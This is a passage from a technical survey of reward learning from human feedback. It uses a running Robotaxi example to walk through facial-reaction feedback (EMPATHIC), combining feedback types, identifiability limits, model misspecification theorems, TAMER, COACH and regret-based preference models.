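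That reason supports a slightly different claim. If the watcher sees the reward and reacts only to it, then *once the reward is known*, the ranking gives no further information about the face. A pleased look after a gain is equally likely whether the gain came from a passenger or a parked car. The derivation needs the mixture of faces to be the same under every ranking even when the reward is unknown, and this also depends on how often each reward comes up:

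P(x | m) = sum over the three rewards of P(x | reward) × P(reward | m)

Suppose people look happy after 60 per cent of gains and 30 per cent of losses. If the taxi drives onto each kind of object equally often, one event in three is a gain under every ranking, so people look happy 40 per cent of the time and the step is correct. If instead 80 per cent of the events involve passengers, 10 per cent roadblocks and 10 per cent parked cars, the step is wrong because the mixture of faces depends on the ranking. People look happy 54 per cent of the time if passengers are worth 6, but 33 per cent of the time if parked cars are worth 6.

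The network's training data determines whether this undermines the taxi's conclusions. The next table shows how much one face after a passenger should change the odds that passengers, rather than parked cars, are worth 6. A factor below 1 is evidence against passengers being worth 6.

| Face after driving onto a passenger | Correct factor | Network trained on equal numbers of each reward | Network trained on 80% gains and 10% of each loss |
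|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Unhappy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 4.6 |

A taxi using the network in the last column would treat even an unhappy face as good evidence that the watcher likes passengers. Dividing each of the network's outputs by the corresponding reward's share of the training data restores both factors to their correct values.

EMPATHIC probably avoided most of this problem, because the rewards in its training drives should have been roughly balanced. In the live sessions, the taxi mainly went for whatever it estimated to be best, so the derivation's independence step must often have been false. But the network still reflected the balanced mixture from training, and the third column shows that such a network gives the right factor however often passengers turn up. The update should therefore have been about right.

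The assumption that people react only to the latest reward is more doubtful. Someone who has just watched the taxi hit four parked cars may be relieved when it picks up a passenger, or may have stopped caring. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that reactions can change with the watcher's understanding of the task and the agent's policy, and that they didn't model changing expectations. The taxi drove in the same haphazard way throughout training but changed its behaviour as it learned in the live sessions, so people may have reacted differently to the same crash at the start and end of those sessions. Dividing by the shares in the training data can't correct for this difference.

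### Combining signals

A common formula makes it easy to combine different kinds of evidence. If signals are independent once the reward function is known, Jeon and colleagues multiply the signals' probabilities, using a separate β for each kind.

In the earlier example, a thousand careful drives and one answer about the two hazards gave the true reward function a probability of 88 per cent. Multiplying in the three invented facial readings from the EMPATHIC example raises it to 93 per cent. This works even though no choice rule produced the probabilities of the facial readings, because the multiplication only requires some probability for each signal.

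The independence assumption can fail here too. A driver who wrongly thinks that roadblocks puncture tyres will steer round them and also vote against them. Multiplying the probabilities of the driving and the vote counts the same false belief twice.

Combining signals also lets a learner choose what to ask for. Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated grids where people never made mistakes. Demonstrations were most useful early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling the details. A learner that could ask for both ended up with less regret than one that used only demonstrations, and learned faster than one that used only comparisons. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of signal is also informative. Someone who switches the taxi off, when they could have tugged the wheel, may be indicating that no small correction would be enough.

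*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on the same ten tasks, including simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations and actions (called descriptions in the paper), and comparisons between such groups. A program generated all the feedback from the tasks' real reward functions, so no people took part.

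Even in this study, Metz and colleagues used the choice rule for only four of the six types. They trained the networks for the other two, ratings and descriptions, to predict the scores directly. They also treated a demonstration as the winner of a comparison with random behaviour, rather than comparing it with every possible route. In their tests, this worked better than comparing it with other imperfect attempts.

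Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice. The two descriptive types generally did best, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. As Metz and colleagues added noise to the feedback, the reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons moved away from the true one faster than those learned from descriptions.

Learning a reward function close to the true one didn't guarantee good behaviour. On a task with a four-legged robot, the match was close but the robot performed poorly. On a task with a humanoid robot, the match was less close but the robot came near expert performance, so good performance doesn't prove that the learner has found the right reward function.

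Metz and colleagues then trained agents on the average of the six learned reward functions. On one running task the average did as well as the best single type, but on a walking task it was no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the more confident networks didn't reliably fix this. Averaging is cruder than multiplying probabilities, because a poor source of evidence counts as much as a good one. The comparison also favors the types of feedback that take longer to give, since every type had 10,000 examples and a person can answer many comparisons in the time it takes to demonstrate a task. Descriptions, the most successful type, are also hard to collect from real people.

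Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a combination on people in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who uses them to make a pizza. The robot knows the recipe but not how the person likes to work. For example, they may want to add the cheese before the sauce, or to have no more than two ingredients on the shared part of the table. The robot has to learn eight numbers that describe these preferences.

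The person can press one button to approve of what the robot has just done and another to disapprove. The robot also observes what the person does with the ingredients. Candon and colleagues call these actions "implicit feedback", but the robot does not use facial expressions. Learning from the actions is inverse reinforcement learning applied to the person's half of the job. The robot can also use what it learns for its own half because Candon and colleagues assume that the same preferences apply to both, so that someone who puts cheese on first also wants the robot to fetch it first.

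The noisy-choice rule applies to both actions and feedback. An action counts as a choice over everything else the person could have done at that moment, and approval counts as a choice of the robot's action over its alternatives. Disapproval counts as a choice of any of those alternatives. Jeon and colleagues instead treat it as a choice of the one trajectory the person expected, so researchers disagree about which choice disapproval represents, even when the person gives it by pressing a button.

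In simulation, using buttons and actions together gave better estimates of the person's preferences. After ten pizzas, the error, averaged over three values of β, was 0.15 with both kinds of evidence, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. The largest error was 0.44, when the robot used only the buttons and assumed β = 0.1. It then treated the presses as close to random, although the simulated person always pressed the right button.

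Candon and colleagues also gave the robot the wrong β for the person's actions. This significantly increased the error, especially when the simulated person had a β of 1 and the robot assumed 10. A wrong β for the buttons mattered less, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12. Ghosal and colleagues also found, in grid worlds, that overestimating how reliable people are did more harm than underestimating it.

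The results with real people were weaker. Twenty-one participants each chose a preference from a list and made three pizzas with the robot. Candon and colleagues estimated each person's β values from a practice pizza beforehand. The error was 0.85 with both kinds of evidence, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues also calculated how often a robot acting on each estimate would have made a move that the person's real preferences ruled out. The rate was 33 per cent with actions alone, 36 per cent with both and 47 per cent with buttons alone, though the gap between 33 and 36 means little with so few people. The robot seems to have learned mostly from people's actions, and it isn't clear that the buttons added anything.

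## Whether the model of the human is assumed or learned

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning usually specify the whole human model before they see any data. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from people whose reward function they already knew, but assumed the rest of the noisy-choice rule. Cui and colleagues learned how facial reactions relate to rewards, using recordings for which they already knew the reward.

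One approach needs a formula and the other needs a known reward, because the person's behaviour alone isn't enough for a program to work out both what people want and how they go about getting it.

### Three explanations of one driver

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

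Here are three planner-reward pairs for a Robotaxi driver who always makes the best move:

| Planner | Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | What a helpful taxi should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the move with the highest return | 6 | −1 | −5 | Pick up passengers |
| Picks the move with the lowest return | −6 | 1 | 5 | Drive into parked cars |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |

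All three drivers make the same moves in every layout. The forced choice between a roadblock and a parked car, which distinguished the two hazards earlier, doesn't distinguish these drivers. The second driver also goes through the roadblock, because hitting it is less enjoyable than hitting the car.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits the driver in this way, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the driver's policy. Watching the driver on more maps can reduce the ordinary ambiguity of behaviour, but it doesn't help here, because such a planner can also output whatever the driver does on the new maps. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

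### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

An obvious objection is that the second and third rows are contrived and an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

If a pair fits the driver, running its planner on its reward function produces the driver's policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The habit pair is that program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, which makes it almost as short as a pair can be. The reversed pair in the second row is the first row with two minus signs added. If an observer gives those two rows equal probability, the average reward is zero for every object, and the taxi has no reason to do anything.

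The argument assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Somebody could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" would exclude it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for real people the true pair is much *longer* than the degenerate ones, so preferring simpler pairs would mean rejecting it. They support this with the complexity of human biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would have to specify how much of each price was bias. The conjecture is probably false for the perfect Robotaxi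 driver, since the true pair is only a search for the best move plus three numbers. But the reversed pair is about as simple, so we still can't choose between them by simplicity.

Hardly anyone worries that people secretly try to get what they hate, but more ordinary pairs of a reward and a model of the human cause the same problem. Suppose a driver crashes through a roadblock to reach a passenger when a four-step detour was available. In the shortened game that ends with the first passenger, a driver with a discount factor of 0.95 would crash only if the roadblock cost less than 0.56. A less patient driver, with a discount factor of 0.9, would crash even at the true cost of 1, because the crash returns 4.40 and the detour returns 4.37. Other layouts might show which of these drivers the observer is watching, but not whether the impatience is a weakness that the taxi should correct or part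 of what the driver wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that settle such questions *normative*, because they determine what counts as a mistake. People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They want researchers to find the smallest set of these assumptions that is enough to infer the rest.

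### How wrong the formula can be

The usual solution is to assume a planner. That planner will be wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) considers a learner with unlimited data that picks a reward function under which its model of the human reproduces the person's behaviour. The paper judges this reward function by two standards. Under the looser one, it must have the same best policies as the true reward function. Under the stricter one, it must put all policies in the same order as the true reward function does. Two reward functions can meet the stricter standard and still differ in scale, or in extra terms that cancel out, like the earlier bonus for entering the right half of the map.

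They applied these standards to three common models: a person who never errs, the noisy-choice rule applied move by move, and maximum causal entropy, Ziebart's model for worlds with chance events.

| Human model | What the data settle if the model is right | Errors that still leave the best policies right | Errors that still leave the whole order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | The best policies, if the person shows every equally good move | None | None |
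| Noisy choice | The order of all policies | Any, if the person sometimes makes every move and makes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The order of all policies | A set with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The noisy-choice rule is therefore much safer than assuming a perfect driver, at least for finding the best policy. Suppose a passenger is ahead, a roadblock is on the left and a parked car is on the right, and what happens afterwards is equally good whichever way the driver goes. The driver takes the passenger 80 per cent of the time but, because parked cars are hard to see, hits the parked car 15 per cent of the time and the roadblock only 5 per cent. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 and can give each move its own reward will infer that hitting the parked car is 2.2 points better than hitting the roadblock, when it is actually 4 points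 worse. The taxi will still go for the passenger, so the error does no harm until the way ahead is blocked and the taxi has to choose between the hazards. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models can guarantee good behaviour once the rules of movement change, even if the model is exactly right.

The impatient driver is a harder case, because the driver's most common move is no longer the best one by the taxi's standards. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the world responds to actions. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the driver uses 0.9 will infer that the penalty for a roadblock is less than 0.56, and will plan a route through one when the true reward function favours the detour. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount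 factor somewhat arbitrarily.

People may not have a single discount factor. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, they sometimes take the $100 immediately. No fixed discount factor produces that reversal. In a longer article from 2024, Skalse and Abate point out that most inverse reinforcement learning still assumes a fixed discount factor.

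These theorems are strict, because a reward function counts as a failure even if its best policies differ only very slightly from the correct ones. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct answer, but their 2023 results don't show how close that answer would be. They also note that some of the failures could disappear if the reward function is restricted to a particular form.

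*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming the noisy-choice rule made inference far worse, both in randomly generated environments and in a driving task with a short-sighted driver. But the observer often did much better by assuming the right kind of irrationality, even in the wrong amount. The roadblock example shows the same pattern. An observer who knows that the driver is impatient, but guesses a discount factor of 0.92 or 0.88 instead of 0.9, calculates a maximum roadblock penalty of 0.85 or 1.19. Both are closer to the correct maximum of 1.03 than the 0.56 calculated by an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95.

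### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how far the inferred reward can be from the truth when the human model is only slightly wrong. It measures the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real policy, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the person's actions. A perfect model has a KL divergence of zero.

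Their first answer is that when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can still lead to a reward function that is almost as wrong as possible. This can happen even if every action the observer saw was the one the person was most likely to take.

Suppose the observer records a single turn of the wheel. Suppose also that people who love hitting parked cars drive as the observer's standard model predicts, except that they choose angles extremely close to the recorded one a billion times more often than it predicts. The interval is so narrow that they still hardly ever choose it, so the model is almost perfectly accurate about them. But the recorded turn is overwhelming evidence that this driver loves hitting parked cars, and the observer will miss it. Hong and colleagues give an example of the same form, also with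 a factor of a billion.

As they point out, nobody behaves like this. The peculiarity has to sit exactly where the observer happened to look. They therefore add a condition, *strong log-concavity*, which rules out such spikes. Roughly, it means that once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. If the person and the model both meet this condition,

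average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The error on the left is in the numbers that define the reward function. The average on the right covers only the situations the person gets into. Halving the divergence halves this limit on the squared error. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward numbers. If the behaviour gives little information about the reward, as with a careful driver who never hits anything, c is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which ordinary-looking behaviour violates the condition.

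Their experiments suggest that natural errors in the human model usually have mild effects on the inferred reward. On three small grids, a simulated person could go to a goal of unknown value or to a nearer one worth 1. Some simulated people were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model. The same pattern held in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, for simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

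Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten real people and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players tended not to allow for gravity, so they crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes they are good pilots will tend to infer the wrong position for the pad. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of the imitation into a model of a nearly optimal pilot, the inferred position got steadily better, and no small error in the model made it badly wrong.

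This is reassuring, but only one number was unknown, and each step moved the model directly towards the right answer. Psychologists trying to improve a theory of human error can't be sure that each change will bring it closer to the truth. The theorem doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. A better model lowers the upper bound on the error, but the error itself could still rise for a while.

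### Learning the planner from known rewards

If the formula is the problem, a researcher can try to learn the planner from people whose reward is already known. This rules out the reversed explanation, because a driver who earns $6 for each passenger, wants the money and keeps picking up passengers is not trying to get the lowest return.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on grids with good and bad squares. Their simulated people had various biases, such as overconfidence, excessive caution and short-sightedness. The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The method has two steps:

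1. On maps where the reward is known, adjust the network until its policies match the person's.
2. On a new map, freeze the network and adjust the *reward function* until the network's policy matches what the person does there.

This method assumes that the researcher knows the reward in the first step and that the person plans the same way in the second. Without the second assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, because a planner that is rational on the training maps and perverse on all others would fit the labelled data perfectly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. It is reasonable for variations on one task, but people probably have different biases for different tasks.

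Shah and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require known rewards. It assumes that people are close to optimal and learns the planner and the rewards together. Both methods had mixed results. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation, and the loss from this was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, researchers would have to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

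### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses no planner. It trains a network to map behaviour directly to the reward. Scott Niekum worked on both this project and EMPATHIC, which does the same with faces.

Their training data cover many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network compresses the behaviour into a short list of numbers that describes the task. Another part uses this list to predict the reward in any situation. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and true rewards. The labelled situations needn't appear in the recorded behaviour, so the researchers can include places where the person never went.

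Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the prediction approaches the average of the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that is best for this average has the highest expected return achievable from the same evidence. In Robotaxi, if the training drivers were evenly split over which hazard is worse, the network would predict a reward of −3 for both hazards after a thousand careful drives. The theorem assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best fit, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

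The main tests used a simulated robot arm that had to either reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. Scripts controlled the demonstrations, and many were deliberately bad. In one set, the arm only reached towards where the object should go and never picked anything up. A new arm trained on the reward functions that the network inferred from these gestures scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. An arm trained on the true reward function scored 0.90, and three standard methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

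In a harder set, the arm circled a point that wasn't the goal. These scores show how much data the method needed:

| Training data | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled situations each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled situations each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled situations each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward function | 0.96 | 0.90 |

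Most failures happened because the labelled situations didn't cover part of the space. The inferred reward function sometimes had a false peak there, and the new arm moved to it.

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran a version of their method on Shah and colleagues' grids. It matched or beat the two-step method for every kind of simulated person, and came close to the best possible score. They suspect it did well because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then run it backwards. So the disappointing result from 2019 seems to reflect the difficulty of learning planners more than that of learning from known rewards.

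The method can handle two of the three drivers in the first table. If the training drivers want passengers and always avoid them, the network learns that avoiding something means wanting it. Schwarzer and colleagues tested a similar case, an arm that reached for the mirror image of its goal. The network handled consistent errors like this better than heavy random noise, because it could learn to reverse them. No method can infer the reward of the driver with a fixed habit, because that driver behaves the same way whatever the reward is. The best the network can do is return the average reward from its training data.

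In the same example, however, a network trained only on people who avoid what they want will infer the opposite of what an ordinary person wants. Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method on new goals, but always with the kind of demonstrator it had trained on, and never with real people. Their full training set contained 128,000 demonstrations, whereas Cui and colleagues had recordings of 51 drives.

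### What the payment has to do

Researchers can set the reward in a simulation, but they have to make real people want something, which is harder when studying faces than when studying actions. Someone told to drive into parked cars can do so without caring about it, and their driving will still show how people pursue that goal. But telling them to want crashes won't make them look disappointed when the taxi misses a car. Cui and colleagues therefore used money to make participants care about the outcome.

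A few participants who don't care about the money would only partly weaken the link between smiles and rewards. In the earlier example, people looked happy after 60 per cent of gains and 30 per cent of losses, so a happy face doubled the odds of a gain. If one participant in five enjoys crashes and looks happy after 60 per cent of them as well, a happy face still multiplies the odds by 1.67. But if everybody enjoys the crashes, happy faces are equally common after gains and losses, and the network learns to ignore them, even from a later user who smiles only when things go well. Recruiting more participants with the same taste for crashes wouldn't help. The weak link between smiles and rewards in the EMPATHIC recordings could come from frustration, as Cui and colleagues suggest, or from people having fun while losing a dollar, and the labels can't distinguish the two.

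A more basic problem is that every paid participant had the same reward function. People may wince at a car crash because they have lost money or because it is a car crash, and the network's training data would be the same either way. The live sessions don't separate these explanations either, since the aim was still to pick up passengers. The transfer to the sorting robot is slightly better evidence because it involved no crashes, but most people would approve of putting cans in a recycling bin even if they weren't paid. By contrast, Schwarzer and colleagues trained their network on many different goals, so it couldn't succeed by learning what people usually want.

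Treating rewards as known is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The researcher assumes that people want the money and that they react the same way when they want something else, rather than assuming that they choose by an exponential rule. The first assumption is easy to believe for a student watching a simulated taxi, but the second has had little testing. The taxi mostly drove well for ten unpaid friends, but they watched the same game as the students.

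### An experiment with six pay scales

A larger version of the EMPATHIC study could test much of this. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of the six candidate reward functions and pay them according to it. A third of the participants would then profit when the taxi hits parked cars. The study could reuse the original taxi, because it headed for each kind of object equally often.

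Each participant would drive, compare clips and watch. The researchers would train the learned models on some participants and test them on the others, first in Robotaxi and then in an unrelated task with its own randomly assigned rewards. On the driving data, they could compare the noisy-choice rule (with β fixed or fitted) to a network that predicts reward directly from behaviour. They would score every method by its regret under the reward function used to pay the participant.

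They should also vary the stakes, from nothing to several dollars a point. If people's reactions to parked cars reverse when the pay reverses, and weaken as the stakes fall, the money is affecting their facial reactions. If the network still ranks passengers first for people who earn money from parked cars, it has learned what people generally think of car crashes.

Such a study would need many more participants than the original, because dividing 17 people among six pay scales would leave about three in each group.

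## Whether the signal reports reward, return or surprise

Before fitting a model of how people respond to an agent, a researcher has to decide which quantity the response measures. For example, a person watching a taxi might press a button marked "good" when it turns towards a passenger, the first of three steps needed to reach them. The reward for the turn is 0, because the taxi hasn't driven onto anything. The return is 5.4 if the taxi goes on to pick up the passenger. The advantage is positive if the taxi often turns the wrong way here, and zero if it always makes this turn. Treating one of these quantities as another can produce the wrong reward function, or a taxi that never picks anyone up.

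### Button presses that already include the future

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that a trainer has already thought about what an action will lead to. For example, someone who praises a turn is praising it for the pickup that should follow. Their TAMER agent therefore learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest prediction, rather than trying to maximize the total feedback it will get later. It ignores silence, since a trainer who gives no feedback may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. In two test tasks, people with no special training taught TAMER agents a good policy in fewer attempts than standard learning programs needed.

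Knox and Stone say that adding up future feedback would be unnecessary computation. In Robotaxi it could also do harm. In the shortened game, which ends with the first passenger, we assume the trainer scores each move by the return it leads to if the taxi drives well afterwards. With a passenger directly ahead, going straight scores 6. Turning left scores 5.4, because the taxi can still reach the passenger two steps later. A TAMER agent goes straight because that move has the higher score.

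For a learner that mistakes these scores for rewards, the best plan is to circle next to the passenger and never pick them up. The pickup earns 6 and ends the game. If the learner keeps turning left instead, it drives round a block of four squares forever, earning between 5.1 and 5.7 on every move, for a discounted total of 108.

### Praise that fades as the agent improves

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy. The trainer compares the action with what the agent usually does, so they may stop praising the taxi without having changed their mind about passengers. Knox and Stone had also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but hadn't tested this.

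The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH, doesn't estimate a reward function. It uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters ∝ feedback × gradient of log P(action | state)

The gradient is the change to the policy that makes the last action more probable. Praise therefore raises that action's probability and criticism lowers it. Zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged, which is right for a taxi that already makes the best move every time.

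Advantages also average to zero over the policy's own actions, as 3.5 and −3.5 did in the first section for a taxi that went straight or left equally often. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this to prove that a version of COACH converges when trainers report advantage, even though it also credits feedback to earlier actions. The feedback on later moves cancels out on average, so it doesn't distort what the agent learns about earlier ones. TAMER-style scores don't cancel, which is why the taxi that added them up went round in circles.

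Reading advantage as plain reward causes a different problem. This time the taxi has a passenger ahead, an empty street on the left and a parked car on the right, and the three moves differ only in their immediate reward. At first the taxi nearly always hits the car, so turning into the empty street is about 5 points better than usual. Later it nearly always takes the passenger, so a pickup is hardly better than usual. If most of the turns into the empty street come from the early stage and most of the pickups from the later one, a learner that averages all the feedback will rank the empty street above the passenger. COACH avoids this by using each press to adjust the policy the taxi was following at the time.

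The mistake is milder if all the feedback refers to one fixed policy. The advantage of an action is then

r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) − V(s)

A signal that reports surprise has the same form as the rewritten reward function in the section on inverse reinforcement learning, with the value function V in place of the arbitrary function h. Planning with it as the reward therefore works on the original map but can fail on a new one.

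### Two clips in which nothing happens

Comparisons raise the same question. The usual model, Bradley-Terry applied to video clips, assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge it by its regret. When no chance events are involved, this is

regret = best return from the first state − (rewards in the clip + best return from the last state)

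with the later terms discounted as usual.

The two models differ on clips in which the taxi doesn't drive onto anything. Both clips below last two steps and start with a passenger four squares straight ahead of the taxi. In one the taxi goes straight, and in the other it turns left twice and ends up heading away from the passenger. The game again ends with the first passenger.

| | Heading for the passenger | Heading away |
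|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest steps to the passenger, counted from the start of the clip | 4 | 8 |
| Best return, counted from the start of the clip | 5.14 | 4.19 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.95 |

If people judge by summed reward, they choose each clip half the time, whatever β is. If they judge by regret, they choose the first clip 72 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 99 per cent with β = 5.

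Suppose the person chooses the first clip. A learner that assumes summed reward can't fit that choice with only three numbers to adjust, one for each kind of object, so it has to treat the choice as noise. A neural network that scores every step can fit it by rewarding the taxi for driving towards passengers. But approaching a passenger is valuable only because it can lead to a pickup. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that the reward functions in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments included anticipated rewards in this way.

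Short clips can also stop just before a disaster. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall that it hasn't hit yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward but also the higher regret. When chance is involved, they calculate regret from the expected return of each action. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, although the win gives that clip a higher summed reward.

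Knox and colleagues also prove that answers based on regret are more informative than answers based on summed reward. With unlimited answers about every pair of clips, the clips with zero regret rank highest, and these show which actions are best in every state. Answers based on summed reward may not show this. In one of their examples, a gamble loses 10 points half the time and wins a prize the other half. A person who never makes mistakes prefers winning to not playing, and not playing to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11 points. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, so these answers don't show whether to take it.

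Another failure affects tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But if the reward for each step was −1, it becomes +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever. The theorem in the section on preference learning that showed answers determine the best policy assumed noisy answers about whole trajectories.

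### What people's choices look like

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The regret model assumes people can recognize good decisions, so the researchers made the best route hard to work out from most squares. They excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

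The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The summed-reward model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 54 per cent, and the regret model gave them 57 per cent. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. Stronger evidence for regret is that, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on how promising the van's position was at the start and end of each clip, which summed reward leaves out.

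The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model when the sets of answers were small, though both always did with large sets. The comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, summed reward produced policies worse than driving at random.

Marklund and Van Roy point out that interpreting preferences as regret can also mislead a learner when the viewer misunderstands the environment. For example, a viewer might prefer a clip in which a taxi heads left because they wrongly think that a taxi leaving the left edge of the map reappears on the right, next to a passenger. A learner that knows the map, and assumes the viewer does too, will take the preference as a sign of low regret and conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

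Marklund and Van Roy propose a third score, the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the rewards in the clip to the return that the *person* expects afterwards. That expectation may be wrong, so the learner estimates it together with the reward function. In this example, it can attribute the preference for heading left to a high expected return at the left edge, without changing the reward function. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, this method recovers a reward function with the person's real priorities, even if people actually judge by summed reward. One assumption is that the person thinks a clip has only a passing effect on the distant future. Their tests used simulated choices, so it isn't clear how well the method would separate real people's goals from their beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

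### Teaching people to answer by the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. They used the delivery game again and taught everyone the same reward function. They then tried to get some people to judge clips by summed reward and others by regret, and compared each group with people who received no such guidance.

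| What the researchers did | People in each group | Did answers move towards summed reward? | Did answers move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the score of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the score, then switched to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

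Showing people the scores was only a proof of concept, because it requires already knowing the reward function. The other methods are practical, and changing the question takes almost no effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's answers towards summed reward. So two groups with the same information about the rewards can give different answers because the question was worded differently.

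Training people to follow a preference model didn't always produce a better reward function. After people learned to calculate summed reward, their answers matched that model more closely, but the reward functions learned from them led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. They suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret had tired people out. Regret training also had less room to help, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than people trained in summed reward followed summed reward.

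Another test added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. The researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would judge clips by how the van's prospects had changed, including through luck. Instead, the question significantly moved answers towards regret. Most groups had nine or ten people, so the exact effects of the wording are uncertain, but researchers clearly can't assume that a question will elicit the quantity they intend. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this to matter less for most current training of language models, where people compare single answers and the models of human preference largely coincide.

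### What the face network couldn't predict

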